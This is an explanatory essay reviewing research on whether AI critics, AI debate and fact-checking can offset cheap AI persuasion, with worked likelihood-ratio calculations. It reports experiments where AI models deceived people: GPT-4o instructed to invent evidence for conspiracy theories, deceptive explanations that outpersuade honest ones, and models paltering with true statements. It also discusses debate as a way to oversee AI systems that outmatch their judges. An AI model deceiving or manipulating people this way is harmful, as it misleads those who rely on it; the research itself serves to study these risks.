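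It is also unclear how far a good record in one area carries over to another. Tetlock found no reason to think that distinguished political scientists read emerging situations any better than attentive readers of the New York Times. AI forecasters have earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within months, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks researchers now need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds of questions. An excellent record of predicting next quarter's car sales could make a system's views on 2060 very persuasive without making them any more accurate.

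### Questions that resolve late or never

Hanson imagined bets on Wegener's theory of continental drift that a body of geologists would settle after a century. At 3% interest, $1 payable in a hundred years is worth about 5 cents today, so few people would tie up their money that long to correct a wrong price. Hanson answers that bettors needn't wait for the verdict, because Wegener or his children could have sold their bets at a profit as evidence came in and the price rose.

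Another solution is to find an event in the near future that the two sides predict differently. Suppose the event has a 70% chance of happening within a year if the long-range claim is true, and a 40% chance if the claim is false. A listener who starts at 50% should go to 64% if the event happens and 33% if it doesn't. The two sides have to agree on those percentages beforehand, because afterwards the losing side could use a chatbot to argue persuasively that the event was never relevant.

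Political arguments are often about what a policy would do, and conditional forecasts address this directly. A forecaster might estimate how many Americans will lack health insurance in two years if Congress repeals the Affordable Care Act, and how many if it doesn't. Only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored, and a market has to refund the bets on the other. The forecasts can also mislead, as Alexander explains with an example about elections and the economy. In the insurance case, Congress might be more likely to repeal the law in a recession, when people lose their insurance along with their jobs, and the forecasts would then make repeal look worse than it is.

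Forecasters can reduce this problem by specifying more of the circumstances, such as whether there is a recession. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but not for AI. AI may not forecast them well, though. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before Alexander wrote, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing, and see what difference it makes.

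None of this helps with a question that has no outcome to wait for. Hanson limits his idea of progress to questions on which enough study eventually brings nearly everyone to the same answer, and he suspects that the morality of abortion and the nature of God may not be among them. Some moral disputes include a factual one. People who disagree about the death penalty often disagree about whether it deters murder, and they could bet on what happens to the murder rate in a state that abolishes it. But they might agree on every such fact and still disagree about the penalty, and then they would have only arguments to rely on.

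## The view that AI critics can restore the balance

Supporters of AI critics think that people who have only arguments to rely on needn't give up on them, because language models have made criticism as easy to produce as the arguments it answers. A reader who has just finished a persuasive essay can paste it into a chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. A few years ago, the reader would have needed a knowledgeable friend with time to help.

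Their case is strongest where bad arguments used to go unanswered. Few historians bother to rebut a pseudohistorian point by point, but a chatbot will attempt it within a minute. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argued that AI would contribute most to public knowledge by doing clerical work, such as tracing where a claim came from, working out which evidence it depends on, and collecting the best arguments for and against it. Few people have time for this work, and an AI system doesn't need to be wiser than its user to do it.

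Criticism may also favour the truth, because someone arguing for a false claim has to make every step look sound, while a critic needs to find only one bad step. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei relied on this idea in 2018, when they proposed AI debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They conjectured that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

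### From a long argument to one step

The simplest way to use an AI critic is to ask for a counterargument, which is mainly useful for supplying what the first essay left out. If an advocate has cited three favourable studies out of ten, the counterargument may mention some of the other seven. But the existence of a counterargument is hardly evidence against a claim, since a chatbot would have produced one even if the claim were true, so the reader has to find specific points in it to check.

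A critique assistant helps by marking particular errors and omissions in a text. Suppose the haulage company's report on the old bridge goes wrong at step 14, which uses the fatigue limit for modern steel, although the original drawings in an appendix show wrought-iron beams. A shopkeeper reading with ordinary care would almost certainly miss this. If an assistant puts the two lines side by side, the shopkeeper only has to see that the metals differ, but still has to trust the assistant that the difference matters and that the report doesn't deal with it elsewhere.

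AI debate adds an opponent who can dispute such points. Suppose a council's case for a swimming pool rests on a yearly running cost with 64 items, one of which is too low. The critic says the total is wrong. The defender then has to give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the critic picks the half with the wrong subtotal. They split that half in the same way, and after six rounds only one item is left, perhaps the gas bill. The judge only has to check that item, which can be compared with the bill from a similar pool. The defender loses at once if the subtotals don't add up, and a critic who was bluffing loses when the last item turns out to be correct.

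Irving and his co-authors gave a mathematical version of this. A judge with limited computing time who checks a single argument can settle only the problems in the class NP. With two perfectly skilled debaters, the same judge could settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. They also tried a toy version in which the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two AI systems arguing for different digits chose them.

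This doesn't work on every argument. Researchers call an argument obfuscated if a critic can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't say which step is wrong. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate research at New York University and Anthropic, mentions another limit, which is that debate doesn't work if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. The shopkeeper, who can't assess a step about metal fatigue, also couldn't assess many of the objections to it, because they would be about metal fatigue too.

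### What surviving a critic is worth

A critic is useful only if its objections convince readers more often when the claim is false. Suppose readers accept the critic's objection to 60% of arguments for false claims and 20% of arguments for true ones. Readers then reject the objection 80% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 2 for the claim. When readers accept the objection, the ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.6, or one third.

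| | Useful critic | Critic equally convincing against both |
|---|---|---|
| Objection accepted if the claim is false | 60% | 60% |
| Objection accepted if the claim is true | 20% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio if the argument survives | 2 | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio if the argument falls | 0.33 | 1 |
| Confidence if it survives, starting from 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Confidence if it falls, starting from 50% | 25% | 50% |

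The reader gains nothing from the second critic and has spent time reading its objections. The reader may still feel they have gained something, because they have now heard both sides.

The useful critic would restore much of the evidential value that arguments lose when they are easy to produce. If 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones have a strong argument, a true claim is only 1.06 times as likely as a false one to have one. If the critic's objections succeed at the rates above, 76% of true claims and 36% of false ones have a strong argument that survives, which raises the ratio to 2.1.

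In that calculation, the arguer gets only one attempt. But a lobbyist can run each draft past the same critic and publish the first that passes. If the critic's verdicts on the drafts are independent, at least one of five drafts arguing for a false claim will pass 92% of the time, and the ratio for the published draft drops to 1.08. The critic is more useful if it finds the same underlying error in every draft, since rewording won't remove it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), which describes a trial of AI reviews at a large AI conference, reports that some respondents feared authors would tailor their papers to the AI's preferences.

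### Debates before human judges

The early experiments used stories, because a judge who hasn't read a story depends on people who have. In the work described in the New York University talk, student debaters argued for rival answers to questions about long stories, and judges saw only the parts of each story the debaters quoted. The judges eventually got about 84% of answers right, roughly 10 percentage points more than with a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Even after months of practice, they confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions.

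In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the student debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single AI adviser, and 60% with no help. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text, so the judges had some evidence they could rely on.

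The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to persuade a judge. This made AI judges more accurate when they watched a debate and less accurate when they heard from a single adviser. This is the best evidence for the view, because it suggests that the effect of persuasive skill on accuracy can depend on whether an opponent replies. However, the debaters could read and quote a text that contained the answers, and the judges couldn't see it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, note that when debaters had no such private information, earlier studies didn't consistently find debate better than letting AI judges answer directly.

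In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on contested facts, which are closer to what people argue about. They recruited 68 Americans, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates between two copies of GPT-4o. It went from 61.4% to 60.0% after conversations with a single copy, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

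Their figures also allow a rough estimate of a critic's likelihood ratio if we treat each judge's first answer as the claim the critic attacks. The estimate below covers the judges with mainstream views.

| What the judges heard | Wrong answers they gave up | Right answers they gave up | Ratio if the answer survived | Ratio if it fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing against their answer | 78% | 61% | 1.8 | 0.78 |
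| A debate | 43% | 13% | 1.5 | 0.31 |

The lone critic corrected more mistakes, but it also talked people out of most of their right answers, so a change of mind was weak evidence that the first answer had been wrong. A change of mind after a debate was much better evidence. This suggests that people who ask a chatbot to attack an essay should also have something defend it.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 507 people and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The claims were about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while it stayed at about 50% with a single adviser. However, the final score after a debate is not clearly better than guessing. The percentages match 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 judges. These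 judges began below chance, so tossing coins would also have raised their accuracy, to about 50%.

The judges could partly tell when they were right. Of all those who had read a debate on the claim, 61.3% were correct, compared with 74.0% of those whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Pooling judgments also helped. When the researchers combined judges' answers and weighted them by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Staying at 50% after reading a debate is reasonable, and the talk on debate research recommends it whenever neither side has made a complete case.

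Carro and colleagues found it unreliable to have a cheaper AI model judge the debate, as a busy reader might prefer to do. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Critics that convince when they are wrong

Outside experiments on debate, most people get one AI verdict with an explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Without help, people judged 59% of the claims correctly. They judged 74% correctly with an explanation from ChatGPT and 73% with passages from Wikipedia, though the passages took two and a half times as long to read. But ChatGPT was wrong on 22% of the claims, and on those, people who read its explanations were right only 35% of the time,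 compared with 49% for people without help.

The researchers then had ChatGPT argue both sides, which is close to asking it for a counterargument. Readers' accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on the claims it had got right. By these figures, seeing both sides helps only if the AI's own verdicts are right less than about 60% of the time. It would therefore hurt someone consulting a reliable system, but help someone reading an essay that a chatbot may have written to order. Even when readers saw both sides, a made-up fact could still mislead them. For example, ChatGPT supported the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins simply by repeating it, and some readers believed it, though he ranked fifth.

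Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, measured how much a deceptive explanation adds to the effect of a wrong verdict. In their experiment, 1,192 Americans rated news headlines or trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from GPT-3, and could then revise their ratings. A wrong verdict of "true" without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. A wrong verdict of "false" lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

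Deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest ones did, perhaps partly because they more often contradicted what people already thought, which left more room for change. But explanations for false headlines worked less well when they were logically invalid, so readers were catching some bad reasoning. Readers who did well on a test of careful thinking were not clearly better protected against deceptive explanations.

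Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found no sign that explanations helped people decide when to trust the AI. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time, and some also saw an explanation. People who read a neutral explanation followed the AI more often, including when it was wrong, and their accuracy didn't improve. Explanations written to be persuasive didn't improve accuracy either.

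People learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out whether its advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than the reliable one did. Someone who uses an AI critic to judge political essays will rarely get such feedback.

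### When the critic works as a source

Fact-checking is the most public use of AI criticism so far. Users of X, for example, can ask its chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans check political headlines with chatbots that searched news sites. A verdict of "false" lowered trust by about 0.8 points on a 5-point scale when the headline was false, and by about 1 point when it was true. Trust in the true headlines had more room to drop because it started higher, but the results show no sign that readers recognized the mistaken verdicts.

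The chatbots still did more good than harm, because they labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly. Readers were relying on the critic's accuracy, as they would with any other source, so its track record matters more than the quality of its explanations. An older system, ChatGPT 3.5, had a much worse record. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, it identified 90% of false headlines, but it also called 20% of true headlines false and gave no definite verdict on another 65%. A reader who took anything short of "true" as an objection would have doubted 85% of the true headlines and at least 90% of the false ones, so the objection was nearly worthless as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.9.

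Critics that only look for faults would also fail many of their users. In *Fact-check?* (2026), Grok rated 19,042 posts true or false after users asked about them, and it rated 51.4% of them true. If Grok was mostly right, about half of these users had doubted something accurate and needed a reason to believe it.

People with strong views may not accept an AI critic as a source. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, looked at transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. The people most invested in a theory often resisted by treating the chatbot as gullible. One told it that it interpreted "everything as sunshine and rainbows". Better objections won't necessarily change that judgment, because it is about the chatbot itself.

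### Critics with the same blind spots

A critic can't object to an error it would make itself. This is a particular danger when the argument and the criticism come from the same model or from two models with similar training. Suppose half of the arguments for false claims rest on errors that the critic shares, and readers accept its objections to those arguments only 20% of the time, as they do for true claims. The overall rate at which readers accept objections to arguments for false claims then drops from 60% to 40%, and the likelihood ratio for a surviving argument drops from 2 to 1.33.

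Scientific reviewing gives some idea of where the blind spots are. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They said the AI reviews made some good points that every human reviewer had missed. One scientist found the AI reviews very good on technical matters, but thought the human reviews made points that "can only come from years of experience". Respondents to the conference trial valued the thoroughness of AI reviews, but complained of nitpicking and misreadings. Nitpicking does harm because a reader who sees twelve objections to a sound paper may conclude that something is wrong with it.

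If everybody uses the same critic, they will miss the same things. In a very small study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper after reading one shared AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only one paper, the closer agreement could easily be chance, but it is what we would expect from a shared critique. If the critique did cause it, the four new scores may be worth little more than one.

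### Who picks the critic

Readers decide when to ask for criticism, and they don't ask about both sides equally. According to *Request a Note* (2025), earlier research found that users of X mostly challenge posts from the other political side. Suppose someone accepts every welcome argument unread and runs every unwelcome one past the useful critic. This person accepts all the false arguments for their own side but only 40% of the false ones for the other side, and rejects 20% of the other side's true ones. Using the critic this way makes them more one-sided, even though it works as intended each time.

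Readers can also choose a critic that suits them. In one experiment, He and colleagues let people choose between a chatbot that used left-leaning news sources and one that used right-leaning sources. Most liberals (88.8%) and most conservatives (64.2%) chose the one that matched their politics. When the researchers assigned the chatbots instead, a chatbot's apparent politics made little difference to how much people lowered their trust in false headlines. But both chatbots had instructions to cite independent fact-checkers where possible, and a party that built its own critic could leave that instruction out.

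Another commenter on Forethought's newsletter predicted that the best AI will always cost far more than the free versions most people use. A company could then use an expensive model to write a case that the public would check with a cheap one. The company might also supply the critic, much as it might pay for a favorable study. Even a free critic isn't necessarily neutral, since whoever runs it decides which sources it relies on.

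Community Notes, the system X uses to attach corrections to posts, offers one way to avoid having a single reader, party or company pick the critic. Anyone can propose a note, and X shows it publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. X now lets AI systems write notes too, but human raters still decide which ones appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

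For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher for helpfulness. The advantage shrank among people with stronger political leanings, especially on the right. Raters also tended to describe the AI notes as more neutral and better sourced. This is good evidence that people on different sides will accept an AI critic, but the ratings measure helpfulness, not correctness, and a fluent note with a subtle mistake might also score well.

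### What would show that criticism is ahead

An experiment could test whether AI criticism has a stronger effect on ordinary readers than AI persuasion. It would need arguments for both true and false claims, on subjects the readers can't check for themselves. The system writing the arguments should be as capable as the critic and able to revise its drafts in response to that critic. Only some readers would get the critic. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) used a similar split. Participants had ten minutes per case to decide whether a court file met each legal requirement, and only one group had an AI assistant that flagged apparently unmet requirements.

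AI critics would be restoring the balance if arguments that survived criticism had a clearly higher likelihood ratio than the same arguments had without it. Raising the ratio from 1.06 to 2 would be a large success. The gain would also have to last when both the arguer and the critic moved to a stronger model. The evidence on this is mixed. Khan and colleagues found that judges did better as debaters became more persuasive. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four kinds of oversight in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Debate did best of the four at a given gap in skill.

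The experiment should also let some readers choose their own critic and decide when to use it. If the ratio stayed near 2 for those readers too, people could again treat a strong argument that survived criticism as a fairly good sign of the truth. If it stayed there only when researchers chose the critic and made people read its criticism, the remedy would depend on somebody doing the same for the public.

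## Whether AI argues as well for false conclusions as for true ones

People need AI critics only to the extent that AI can argue well for false claims. The strength of an argument is no evidence for its conclusion if AI persuades people of false claims as often as true ones and listeners can't tell the two apart. Both conditions matter. Suppose a chatbot convinces 55% of listeners whichever side it takes, but half of those it convinces of something false suspect it made things up, compared with a tenth of those it convinces of something true. Being convinced without that suspicion is then 1.8 times as likely (0.9 / 0.5) when the claim is true, so a listener could still learn from it.

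To test this, researchers need claims they know to be true or false, and they must assign the AI's side at random. Persuaders who choose their own side will choose one they can argue well, so their results don't show how well they would have argued the other. Researchers have randomly assigned sides on quiz answers, conspiracy theories and election candidates, though a choice between candidates has no true answer. When AI competed with champion debaters, the debaters instead voted on which policy positions everyone would defend.

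### Early comparisons with people

Most early research compared AI's persuasiveness with that of people. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 4,829 people and found that AI-written messages changed attitudes even on polarizing policies such as an assault weapons ban. According to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that each new generation of models was more persuasive than the last. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that the model was more likely than human opponents to increase people's agreement with its side.

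*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness between models and people was 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, but the results varied a good deal between studies. Four of the seven tested single messages rather than conversations, and three of those four used GPT-3 family models. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average is weak evidence about current models.

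Comparing AI's persuasiveness with that of humans also gives little evidence about whether AI argues as well for false conclusions as for true ones. A model could be more persuasive than every human and still be twice as convincing when it is right as when it is wrong.

### Training models to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues built on three experiments, published in *Science* in 2025, in which 76,977 people in Britain talked to language models about politics. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. An AI fact-checker with web access rated 466,769 of the models' claims, and on a sample of claims its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points.

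As Petrova (2025) puts it in her title, *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. Many people had feared that it would instead persuade by tailoring arguments to each listener. The most effective of eight prompts told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. Prompting raised persuasiveness by up to 27% and extra training by up to 51%, while making a model ten times larger added only about 1.6 points.

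One kind of training worked by selecting replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a conversation would be. At each turn, the model talking to the participant wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With this help, a small open model that almost anyone could run became at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024.

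| Change to the model | Change in persuasive effect (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the reply with the best predicted effect | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating very persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Telling a large Llama model to make up information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

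The second row is close to what Deller predicted, since the researchers trained for persuasion, which they could measure, and accuracy fell, though only slightly. The much larger drop in the first row came with an ordinary update by OpenAI.

The last row suggests that falsehoods didn't cause the gain. A model told to invent things was no more persuasive than one told to use information. David Rand, who worked on these experiments, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). More likely, a model pressed for more facts also produces more wrong ones. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That works out at about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, and 15.5 accurate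 ones instead of 4.7.

Across versions of the same model, persuasiveness and accuracy sometimes moved in opposite directions, so persuasiveness isn't a reliable sign of accuracy. But this doesn't show that models argue equally well for true and false conclusions, because the issues were policy positions, about half left-leaning and half right-leaning, that nobody could mark true or false.

### Counting claims

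The later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and tested the AI against stronger opponents. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI led elite debaters by 4.6 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and ordinary people by 8.2. In a fourth experiment, it got people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than canvassers did.

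The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They improved by about 1 point, which could be chance. Limiting the AI to human speed and length reduced the gap to zero, give or take 1.7 points. Normally the AI sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

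Hackenburg and colleagues favour claim density as the explanation, meaning the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The limits cut this from about 37 to 12. Listeners' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned from it fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while their sense that it understood them fell by only 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, average claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasive effect.

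The 89% figure describes 13 averages, and averaging removes nearly all the variation between individual listeners. Claim density therefore predicts far less than 89% of the differences in how much individuals change their minds. In the 2025 experiments, which compared many more conditions, it explained 44% of the differences, or 75% among models that developers had trained themselves. The groups also differed in more than their number of claims. Slowing the AI down changed the length of its messages too, so the experiment can't show whether speed, length or the number of claims mattered.

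Other evidence supports the explanation. When the researchers put claims and words in the same statistical model, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion. Once they adjusted for claims, it made no clear difference whether the persuader was a person or an AI. Coaching gives another rough check, because it led debaters to make 54% more claims. A curve through the fast and slow AI's results would predict a gain of about 1.6 points from that increase. The debaters gained 1 point, with a margin of error that easily includes 1.6. In the contests with debaters, the AI used fewer words of total conviction, such as "completely", than people did, which counts against Liu and colleagues' alternative explanation that AI uses more of them.

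Nobody yet knows why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one that a particular listener cares about. Listeners might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. How reasonable they are being depends on which explanation is right. Fifteen accurate facts about a housing policy are a reason to reconsider it, even after allowing for how they were selected, but the length of the list alone is not much of a reason when a chatbot can make any list long.

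### Whether listeners notice

After each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and compared the ratings with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, which is the most important result for this question. It means that inaccuracy accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in participants' suspicions. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

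Both measurements are noisy, which makes any correlation look weaker than it is. The accuracy ratings came from an automated fact-checker, and the suspicion came from a single question. But even if half of the variation in each were noise, the true correlation would be only about 0.1. People in these conversations had almost no ability to sense when a persuader was feeding them errors. (They may have done better on subjects they knew well, and nobody asked them to check anything.)

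Listeners react to warnings about a source. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT persuaded them less if they had read that it was politically biased, so the warning helped preserve the misconception.

If listeners respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are accurate, AI should be about as persuasive when it argues for something false as when it argues for something true. Two sets of experiments have tested this directly.

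### Right and wrong quiz answers

Liu and colleagues gave people ten questions with two possible answers each, on trivia, optical illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders for convincing them. Everyone knew that the advice might not be helpful, and nobody was allowed to search the web.

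| Who argued for an answer | Quiz takers who chose it when it was right | Quiz takers who chose it when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 29.8% | 2.4 |
| A person | 78.0% | 37.6% | 2.1 |
| Claude | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.8 |

Claude's listeners were 1.8 times as likely to end up with the answer it argued for when that answer was right as when it was wrong. (A separate measure of how often people complied with their persuader puts the ratio at 1.9 for Claude and 2.4 for human persuaders.) This advantage for truth came from what listeners already knew, since people who heard no argument preferred right answers to wrong ones by 2.4 to 1 (first row). Hearing from Claude made listeners' final choices a worse guide to the truth than if they had worked alone. It raised accuracy by 12.2 points when Claude argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when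 Claude argued for the wrong one.

The follow-up experiment with DeepSeek v3 had similar results. Accuracy was 75.3% without help, and the model raised it by 8.3 percentage points when truthful and lowered it by 17.5 when deceptive.

Quiz takers became warier over the ten questions. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers showed no clear decline. After people had stayed at least 80% sure of a correct answer that Claude argued against, they went along with Claude on 60.5% of questions, down from 72.6%. Agreement with human persuaders showed no such drop. So repeated contact can expose a dishonest arguer, at least when people already know a few of the answers, but someone asking about an unfamiliar tax might never get the chance to catch it.

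### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Quiz takers could rely on what they knew, but Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied people who were unsure, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of their 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were undecided about, rating their confidence in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned an AI to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

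The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. The experiment had no control group, but earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change in people who had talked to an AI about something else. In the second experiment, one person's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied some made-up evidence.

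Participants rated the AI's arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it argued for the theory and 3.84 when it argued for the truth, and considered it about equally unbiased either way. They also said it told them more that they hadn't heard before when it argued for the theory. False evidence has an advantage here, since nobody can have heard it before.

The ordinary GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, did just as well in both directions and almost never refused. In the fourth experiment, three newer models also persuaded people in both directions, though not equally well. Claude Opus 4.6 moved people 23.2 points towards conspiracies and 17.1 away from them, Grok 4 moved them 20.9 and 18.5, and Gemini 3 Pro moved them 16.1 and 25.3. When the models argued for conspiracies, 41% of Claude's supporting claims were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Claude was the most persuasive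 of the three for conspiracies and had the smallest share of false claims, but three models are too few to conclude much from that.

### Where the truth did better

Large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the conspiracy, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points in that condition, compared with 7% when the AI argued for the conspiracy. If this holds generally, being moved that far has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in favor of the AI's conclusion, and a large change of mind is better evidence than a slight one. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, but it appeared again in the fourth experiment. People's starting points may also explain part of it. Someone has to start at 40 or higher to fall 40 points, and at 60 or lower to rise 40. The average start was 55, so more people probably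 had room to fall that far than to rise that far.

Telling the model to be accurate made a bigger difference. In the third experiment, GPT-4o was told to use only truthful arguments, and its effect fell to 4.6 points when it argued for conspiracies but stayed at 11.0 points when it argued against them. The effect for conspiracies fell partly because, in 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote one, it didn't, and often argued against the conspiracy as it went through the facts. Even when it did argue for the conspiracy, its effect was only 64% of the ordinary model's.

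But 64% is still a lot for an arguer restricted to the truth. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model was "paltering", or misleading people with true statements. They also found that in the quarter of ordinary GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a conspiracy still raised belief by 11.5 points. Checking each claim separately won't catch this, just as it won't catch an advocate who cites only the three favourable studies out of ten.

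GPT-5.2 tried to argue for conspiracy theories in only 21% of the conversations where its instructions told it to. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. If it nearly always agrees to argue for true claims, a case written by GPT-5.2 is about 4.7 times as likely to exist when the claim is true as when it is false, and finding one should raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 82%. That ratio would be much better than 1.06, but the reader would have to know which model wrote the text, and anyone GPT-5.2 refused could use Grok instead. Refusals also help only when the model can recognize a claim as false, so they wouldn't help with a health insurance law that experts disagree about.

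People were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After hearing the case against a conspiracy, the share who would post something in its favour fell by 23.9 points and the share who would post something against it rose by 22.2. After hearing the case for a conspiracy, the share who would promote it rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither rise was clearly more than chance, perhaps because people worry about looking foolish. These were only stated intentions, but they suggest that a false belief spreads less easily from person to person than from a chatbot to one person.

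Corrections also favoured the truth. Participants who had heard a case for a conspiracy learned afterwards that the AI might have deceived them, and then talked to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, their belief in it fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The person worried about chemicals from aircraft ended at 10%. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against a conspiracy also got a correction, but kept their new view. These results are encouraging for supporters of AI critics, but the correcting AI had the whole transcript and the first AI's instructions to mislead, which a reader's own critic wouldn't have.

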